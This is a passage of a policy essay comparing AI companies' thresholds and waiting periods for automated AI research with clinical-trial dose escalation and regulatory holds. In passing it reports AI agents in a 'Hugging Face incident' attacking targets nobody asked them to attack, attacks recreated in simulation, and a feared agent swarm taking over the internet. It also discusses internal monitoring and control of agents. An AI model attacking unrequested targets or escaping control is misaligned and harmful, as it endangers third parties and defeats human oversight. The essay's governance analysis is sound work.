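Days are a poor unit for measuring the wait, because the amount of work agents do in a day depends on how many are running. Frontier reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Suppose a company operating at that scale tested a new permission on 16 agents running continuously for four weeks. They would do 10,752 agent-hours of work, which 30,000 agents would finish in about 22 minutes. A fault that occurs on average once every 10,000 agent-hours would have about a one-in-three chance of not appearing during the test. If all 30,000 agents then got the permission, the fault would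 appear every 20 minutes on average.

The window should therefore include a minimum amount of work. The company would need about 30,000 hours of agent work to have a 95% chance of seeing that fault at least once, which would take 16 agents 78 days. Using 160 agents would cut this to eight days, but ten times as many agents is a larger dose, so the company would have to approve that increase first.

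The window needs a minimum number of weeks as well as a minimum amount of work. A company with enough agents could complete the work in an afternoon, but people would take longer than that to lose their understanding of the code and to notice that they had.

For permissions that affect how the next model is trained, the natural unit for the wait is a model generation. The company would widen such a permission only after it had trained a successor under the current permission and tested it. But generations may get shorter. Frontier suggests watching how long each model takes to build and independently validate its successor, and Pesce warns that systems that keep improving after release could remove the gap between generations. If a generation shrank from six months to two, a wait of one generation would also shrink to two months, even though people would need as much time as before to find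 any harm.

Waiting for a successor also delays the reviewers' evidence until a new model exists, and that model may behave differently from the one they were studying. The company could get some evidence sooner by training two small models, one with the agents' contributions and one without, and comparing them. It should still keep the full-size successor out of research until it has examined that model too, because results from small models may not carry over, as in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors.

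## What stages and thresholds have AI companies set?

AI companies mostly govern automated research with capability thresholds. A threshold is more like the maximum exposure in a trial protocol than a dosing schedule, because it marks a single level and the company decides how fast to approach it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two for machine-learning research, one for automating the work and one for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, Google listed both as not reached on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

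In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Its documents from that year show how the company acted as it approached that threshold.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that dates from September 2023. The latest version that Anthropic (2026) lists on its website is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes its two routes to the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other needs no such model, but three conditions must hold:

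- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace. The baseline takes in both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continued, it would probably bring even more acceleration.

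Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity. Cotra calculates that it requires at least a fourfold speedup in research labour. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, could be read either way. It described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to refer to productivity. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) says that version 3.1, from April, settled on overall progress and did not significantly change the policy's substance. But the choice matters a good deal, because staff surveyed in March reported a median speedup of 4x. Even if the true figure was half that, Anthropic might already have met the threshold on the productivity reading.

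Whether the threshold has been reached depends as much on the baseline as on the definition. Multiplying Epoch AI's 90% speedup from April 2024 by METR's 1.9 times after October 2025 gives a pace about 3.6 times that of early 2024, although one figure covers all developers and the other only Anthropic. The pace had therefore more than doubled from the years before reasoning models well before anyone at Anthropic thought the threshold was close. Version 3.4 compares the pace with the fastest earlier stretch, so it does not count the 2024 speedup.

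That is reasonable if the aim is to detect AI systems speeding up their own development, since AI agents did little of the work in 2024. But for human oversight, the total pace matters more than its cause, because a reviewer who has to check twice as many results a month is just as overloaded whether the extra results come from AI agents or from a better training method.

### The threshold that came before

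Anthropic used to have a lower threshold as well. In March 2025 it split its rules on automated research into two levels. A model would reach the first, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the second if it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI systems. Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them.

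In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it wanted. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic could not show that the model was below the threshold, so it did what it would have had to do above it, as a cautious trial does when a blood test is ambiguous. This was easier because the required action was writing a report, a small burden compared with slowing research. A company that had to stop work for three months after crossing a threshold would have a much stronger incentive to find reasons to think it hadn't crossed it.

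### From “less than a factor of 2” to “met”

Two weeks after that determination, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company now publishes periodic risk reports covering all its deployed models, and METR has reviewed the first two reports' claims about automated research.

The first, from February, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that the model could not automate research in key fields. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. More importantly, it criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The threshold Anthropic met in November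 concerned this kind of acceleration.

The second report came out in August and runs to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now scored so high on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer show how much better the newest models were.

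The sequence of documents after that is unusually well recorded:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI speeds up progress "by less than a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | No current model designated as exceeding the threshold |
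| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

In the private report, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic also wrote that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. If they had, Anthropic took 118 days to announce it. If the length of task that models could complete was doubling every four months, it would almost have doubled in that time.

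In October, Anthropic also warned investors that it might not identify an acceleration "until after it has occurred". A week later it added that this had already happened. These disclosures are a strong argument for planning increases in advance.

In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The determination is therefore compatible with the system card for Mythos 5.2, which covers only that model. But if the company has crossed a threshold and none of its models has, it is unclear what should be held back. In a clinical trial, a dose-limiting event is tied to a particular dose, so investigators know which dose to stop giving.

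Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who wanted to know whether the company thought it had passed one of its main safety limits had to read the filing, which was written for potential buyers of its shares.

### Acting on a forecast

Letting expectations count was sensible, because benchmark trends confirm a faster pace too late to act on. But such forecasts have a poor record. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and METR had to leave out the forecasts it saw. According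 to Brinsa, METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Even without forecasts, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's 95% interval for the rise in the benchmark index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is between 35% and 60%. Cotra concluded from the same assessment and the policy's conditions that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

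As with raising a dose, it would be safer to treat the threshold as met until the evidence ruled out a doubling. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to act no later than August, when it privately thought a doubling was plausible. The rule would cause some false alarms, which are easy to tolerate if the first consequence is closer monitoring but harder if it is a halt.

### What Anthropic has to do now

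The measures that Zinner lists for this threshold do not include a halt. Anthropic plans to reach "eyes on everything", its term for recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, partly by examining their inner workings. It aims for its own testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than everyone in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Future risk reports are to describe progress on these measures, subject to outside review.

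The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Since April, the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. Every company already has this freedom, so stating it does not create a stopping rule.

The planned monitoring would still be valuable. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the company might lose sight of some processes, making them hard for any person or group to understand and control. Complete records would at least let people reconstruct what agents had done. They would be more useful if the company also decided beforehand which findings would lead it to reduce the agents' permissions.

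Some controls on internal use existed before the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before a model enters internal use, reviews of code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers that block actions. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is the right division for deciding where repeated testing is enough and where a barrier is necessary. Of these controls, the review before internal use is the most like a trial's decision meeting, but it is a decision about the model as a whole, not about how much research the model may do.

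When it announced that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

### Two weeks before each new model

The first concrete limit on using new models for research came at the end of November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) includes the wording. Amodei presented the wait as a first small step towards a speed limit, not as a consequence of the threshold.

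Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time such waits would buy, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
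| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The first delay is roughly the length of a single wait, however many models the company trains, because the previous model continues the research in the meantime. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A company that released many small upgrades, none of which clearly advanced the frontier, would wait less often. For comparison, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay.

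Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Even if six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days.

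Both critics judge the wait by how much it delays. In a drug trial, the purpose of waiting is to learn something, and two weeks is more useful for that than it sounds. About 72 agents working around the clock could complete 3,000 eight-hour test runs in 14 days. If the runs were independent and clean, they would rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. Little would change during the wait, since the tasks that models can complete grow by only 8% in 14 days at a rate of doubling every four months.

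Unlike a clinical observation window, this wait comes before the first dose, like another two weeks of animal studies for a drug. The model does no capabilities research during the wait, so nobody can observe what happens when it does. Slow harms, such as flawed evaluations or staff who no longer understand the code, would not begin until day 15. The commitment as worded also ends on a set date, whatever the tests have shown by then, and does not limit how many projects can start using the model that day.

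It will also be hard to define what the wait forbids. According to Lifland, Amodei describes using AI to improve the next generation as a spectrum. The mundane end includes jobs that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code to filter data or making calculations on chips more efficient, and both can improve the next model. If the wait allows this work, much of the research that helps a successor can continue. Otherwise, Anthropic will need to check what thousands of agents are working on.

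### Limits closer to a dose

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested something more like a series of steps. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt "common limits", defined partly by pretraining loss. A company would promise to stay below each limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how its AI systems behave. If the limits were close together, the distance between them would be a step size.

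If the limits were 0.05 apart on OpenAI's measure of loss, a company would have taken more than two years to get from one to the next at the pace before February 2026, but would take about four months at the pace since then. Reviews would therefore become more frequent automatically as progress sped up, whereas annual reviews would not. However, pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a model could become much better at research without reaching the next limit. Pretraining loss also measures how capable the model is, not how much the company lets it do.

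Forethought put its danger threshold at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. This would probably require automating more than three-quarters of AI research tasks. If a company had been halving the compute it needed each year, tripling that pace would mean three halvings a year, so after a year the same hardware could do eight times as much.

That sounds stricter than it is when compared with Anthropic's doubling, because Forethought counts only software. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress can require algorithms to improve three times as fast. By that calculation, the two thresholds are almost the same apart from their baselines, and Anthropic now expects about the pace that Forethought considered dangerous.

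The AI Futures Project favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland prefers this to blocking models that reach a capability threshold before safety measures have caught up, and expects blocking decisions to involve contested judgement calls as long as the science of assessing risk is so immature. A cap would be the closest of these proposals to limiting a dose, but it would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

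### How they compare with a trial protocol

The AI companies' rules and the main alternatives cover only some of what a trial protocol specifies:

| Rule | Size of the next step | One case first | Time to observe | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's doubling threshold | Not set | No | Not set | Nothing automatically |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A whole new model | No | None in real research | Capabilities research with that model, for 14 days |
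| Pachocki's common limits | The gap between limits | No | Until a monitoring milestone | Progress past the limit |
| Forethought's speed limit | Not set | No | Not set | Going faster, unless a less cautious rival is ahead |

Of the missing features, a sentinel would be the easiest to add. A company that already holds back a new model for two weeks could give it to one research project in the third week and to the others in the fourth. No competitor or regulator would have to agree, and the other projects would wait only about a week longer.

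A more serious problem is that Anthropic appears to have no later threshold for automated research. Both of its routes lead to the same threshold, which it has already met through the pace of progress. Yet the most important changes may still be ahead. People at Anthropic still choose most research directions, and Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from the company's own graph that AI will become more valuable than its entire human research staff in late 2027. Between now and then, agents could gain the right to choose experiments, launch large training runs and design their successor without crossing another threshold. The equivalent in a drug trial would be a protocol that set a limit at 10 mg and, once the trial passed it, required only better records at 20 and 40 mg.

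### Why the companies want room to change the rules

Anthropic has a fair argument against precise rules, based on its early experience. Its first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep a model from growing past a danger point between tests. This was the policy's closest equivalent to a step size. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. Its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because the extra time improved them. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

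The three days are a good example of a rule that was too strict. The longer interval is harder to defend in hindsight. The length of tasks AI can complete now nearly triples in six months, so the same schedule is much more generous than it was in 2024.

Competition is the other main reason. The original policy assumed that governments would recognise the risks as AI improved and help with safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as protection against state-backed hackers. Version 3.0 came out of a reassessment of those assumptions, according to AINews. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because its benefits are great. He also believes that good practices spread because rivals copy whatever helps Anthropic recruit, and that this works better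 when Anthropic is in the lead. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown rather than one or two, and would favour pausing AI research as soon as possible. For anyone who accepts that, the details of a 14-day wait matter little. But someone who agrees with Amodei about pausing could still want firmer rules, because a protocol with small steps is meant to let a company continue. It would slow the company mainly through the waits between steps, rather than by stopping its research.

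Drug sponsors also change their protocols, often for good reasons, but they need permission for changes that affect safety, and the people who give it do not profit from the trial. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, clarified the threshold in April and adopted version 3.4 on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR thinks the company's models may have crossed the threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic timed these changes to avoid the threshold, and it later announced that it had met it, though the policy's wording did not require it to. Outsiders still have to trust that the timing was innocent, and a company with worse intentions could have made the same changes on the same dates.

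Harsher rules might also lead companies to disclose less, if every admission of a safety problem triggered a halt. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical of the risk reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. In August, for example, it revealed that a gap in a safeguard against misuse in chemistry and biology had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

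An outside body could approve changes to the thresholds without punishing disclosure. One candidate is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. Since April, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. Also requiring its approval for any change that loosens a threshold would be a small addition, and would affect Anthropic only if it wanted to loosen one.

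## Who could make an AI company wait?

Anthropic could drop its 14-day wait at any time without outside permission. A drug sponsor can't shorten the gap between two doses as easily, because it needs permission from people outside the company to run its trial, and they can withdraw that permission.

### How a drug trial gets permission and loses it

In the United States, a sponsor sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and protocol before anyone takes the drug. If the agency raises no objection within 30 days, the trial can start, provided an ethics committee has also approved it. The committee must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the decision. To sell the drug later, the sponsor needs the FDA's approval, which requires good trial data.

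While a trial is running, the FDA's main tool is the clinical hold, an order to suspend it. The agency can also use a hold to stop a trial from starting. In phase I, the usual ground is that volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk. But the FDA can impose a hold because the sponsor hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk, so it doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous. When METR found the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, it could only say so and look for better evidence. A drug regulator could have stopped the work until the company provided better evidence.

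A hold can cover a whole trial or only part of it, such as doses above a certain level. The FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor first, but if volunteers are in immediate danger, it can order a hold by telephone. It then has 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. The sponsor answers each point, perhaps with new animal data or a lower dose, and the FDA has 30 days to reply once the answer is complete. If the agency is late, the trial stays on hold. In January 2000, four months after Jesse Gelsinger's death, the FDA halted every gene therapy trial at the institute that had treated him.

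The law also makes waiting less expensive. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so each month of trials uses up a month of protected sales. US law can add back to the patent half the time a drug spends in human trials and all the time the FDA spends reviewing the application, up to five years in total. A sponsor whose trial is on hold still loses money, and a competitor's drug may overtake its own, but the competitor needs the same permissions.

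### Why waiting costs an AI company more

An AI company can give its agents a new research permission without telling anyone. It can benefit from that permission before it releases anything, because better agents speed up the rest of its research. Skipping a safety step may therefore get the company a better product sooner, whereas a drug sponsor that did the same would risk losing the approval it needs to make money.

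How much a company loses by waiting depends on how far ahead it is. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American AI companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it most needs one.

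By Lifland's estimates of the delays, a company with a one-month lead would lose about half of it if it adopted the 14-day wait and its rivals did not. With a 60- to 90-day wait, it would fall behind them. But if every American company had to observe the longer wait, their ranking would stay the same, and a six-month lead over China would shrink to about four months.

### The argument over pacing

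The executives who would have to wait have been asking for a slowdown since the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for one because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

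Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and its evaluators have since started work. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for these evaluators, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

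The essay gives medicine as a reason to hurry. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he also suggested reforms to let the FDA approve AI-discovered drugs faster. Drug regulators face the same objection to delay, since people die while a good drug is in trials. The objection is weaker against the waiting period than against a general pause, because a company could still let biologists use the new model from the first day. Patients would wait longer only for discoveries made by later models.

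According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the September essay within hours, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already warned against continuing at top speed. Despite this broad agreement, the companies haven't slowed down much.

Part of the reason is that each company wants the others to slow down too. Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to an article in Lawfare. Verification is hard because outsiders can see that a company has delayed a release, but not whether its agents are still working on the next model. The evaluators would have to be in place at every leading company before anyone could rely on such a promise.

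#### Is it marketing?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Four days after the first essay, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, sent the US Senate a letter asking for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits.

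Sceptics later gained another argument from Anthropic's share price. On 30 November, the company announced the 14-day wait and said it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates. The price rise suggests that investors expected the delay to cost little, though it doesn't show that the delay was insincere.

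The delay involved some sacrifices. Parekh reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but people inside the company will make that judgment.

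Some also suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep others from catching up. According to a post written on behalf of Anthropic and archived by The Code, the company's proposals slow the leaders and spare smaller companies. One example is SB 53, a California law that the post describes as exempting companies below $500 million. Such rules would help challengers at first, but they could protect the leaders later if a challenger came under the strictest rules as soon as it caught up, after the leaders had already used their models to build successors. To avoid this, a waiting period would have to apply to every new frontier model, whoever trained it.

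Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay called for a law that would let the government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. The later position is much stronger, though Anthropic might not have moved so far if the draft had stayed private.

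#### Would the least careful company benefit?

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes what he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under SURA, people who consider their AI company reckless would stop its work or resign, then warn the public. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. He argues that a company can take expensive safety measures only if it has a lead, and that if the leaders paused, others would catch up and take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, but Decker says it had no influence on his views.

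Alexander's fallback plan is for careful companies to get as far ahead as they can, then use their lead to work on safety before releasing a very powerful model. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, thinks this amounts in practice to the familiar claim that the good side must build dangerous AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the obvious choice for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone is to stop, and that continuing needs a very good justification. Häggström believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

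*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that avoids much of this dispute. A leading company would stop its capabilities research on terms it chose and move the staff to alignment and products. If no other company followed, it would resume training. This would limit the company's losses, and the pause might persuade others in a way that a conditional promise cannot. Irving warns that conditional promises aren't necessarily easier to get from companies, because keeping them means acting on ambiguous evidence of what competitors are doing. A pause with a fixed end date would remove some of that ambiguity.

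Decker's argument is strong against a single company stopping indefinitely, but weak against a wait much shorter than the company's lead. A lead also does little for safety if the company never uses it to wait. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month to use this way, Alexander's fallback plan would allow less time for safety work than Anthropic's current six-week delay.

### What could the law require?

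As of December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals before it, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how close they come to a drug trial's system of permissions:

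| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Nearest equivalent in drug regulation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Review of safety data |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval to sell a drug |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Supervision during a trial |

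The MONITOR Act's licence would constrain companies most at release, which is late if the model has already been doing research. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would largely write into law what the Trump administration already does. A power to block models would help with staged escalation only if it also covered their use inside the company.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would address the problem directly but would be hard to enforce. METR needed about a year to report that Anthropic's progress had sped up, so a company could exceed a growth limit for months before anyone could demonstrate it. Limits on what agents may do or how much compute they may use would be easier to check. The FDA similarly limits whom a sponsor may expose to its drug and at what dose, not how quickly the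 sponsor learns about the drug.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, AI could by then complete tasks about 23 times as long (2^4.5 ≈ 22.6). Even if the act became law in January 2027, these measures would start in mid-2028, after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become more valuable to a company than all its human researchers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of politics to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Congress could shorten the delay by starting with a few simple duties, such as requiring companies to tell the regulator before a new model begins research.

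Amodei's own outline for a law, in his second essay, is closer to the FDA's system. It would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. A company would then have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Similarly, the FDA has a 30-day wait before a first human trial and can put the trial on hold if it isn't satisfied. But the FDA can also stop a trial months after it has begun. Amodei also proposes a separate power to block internal work, which the law would need because a waiting period gives an agency no power once it ends.

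He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice far too weak.

The White House has moved faster than Congress on outside checks. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by the company is less independent than a regulator, and can report a problem more easily than stop the work that caused it.

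### Can competitors agree to wait?

Without a law, the companies could agree among themselves to wait, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may prevent even clearly beneficial cooperation on safety. The Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the most severe form of the problem, because the companies would jointly stop developing their most profitable products.

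On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

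Companies that independently take the same position haven't necessarily made an agreement, so public support alone may not be enough for the subscribers to win. A promise to slow down if competitors do the same is riskier, because it can look like an invitation to agree. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could clarify, for example, that companies may share test results and incident reports. Companies would probably want stronger protection before agreeing on when each may resume training.

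The problem doesn't arise if one company decides to wait without consulting anyone, or if the law requires all of them to wait, because neither case involves an agreement.

Agreements between countries are at an earlier stage. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could eventually help countries verify a slowdown, but nothing in that list would make a company wait. Britain also has no AI law of its own to offer as a working example. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international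 agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### What one company can do alone

Much of staged escalation needs neither a law nor an agreement, because it costs a company less than its lead. The main limit is how long everyone has to wait:

| Part of the procedure | Main cost to the company | Can it act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a permission on one project first | The others get it a week or so later | Yes |
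| An observation window of a few weeks | Some of the new model's extra speed, while the old one keeps working | Yes, if its lead is longer than the wait |
| Outside reviewers with access to internal work | Staff time and some secrecy | Yes, but it can later restrict their access |
| A short halt after an incident | Lost research time | Yes |
| A hold of several months | Possibly its whole lead | Only if it accepts falling behind |

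Even the inexpensive measures are easy to abandon when a competitor announces a better model. A company could make them harder to abandon by publishing its rules and giving the reviewers a contractual right to tell the public whenever it shortens a wait. The rules still wouldn't be binding in the way a clinical hold is, but a company that broke them would lose some of the reputation it uses to recruit.

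Anthropic may soon offer something more definite. In a roadmap dated 19 October, it treated the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on each model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company aims to publish a framework on pace by 15 January, or explain why it hasn't. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on government support for embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The framework would be more useful if it stated how long each wait lasts, what evidence ends it and who outside the company can extend it, since it could otherwise just describe the speed at which Anthropic already works.

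A company most needs the state during long holds. If agents did serious damage and the investigation took four months, a company with a one-month lead would have to either resume before it understood what had happened or let competitors overtake it. Their models might have the same fault, since models from other developers behaved similarly in the simulated recreation of Mythos 5's attacks.

The FDA has dealt with this situation in drug trials. In 2010, patients taking tanezumab, an experimental painkiller from Pfizer, developed joint damage that sometimes required joint replacement. The agency first put most of Pfizer's trials of the drug on hold. By the end of the year, it had extended the hold to other companies' drugs that worked the same way, so Pfizer's closest competitors also had to wait.

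## What would a full protocol look like, and where would it fail?

An imaginary laboratory can serve as an example of how the parts of a clinical protocol might fit together in AI research. It runs 40 research projects, all using the same model, and an outside panel can keep a permission frozen. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

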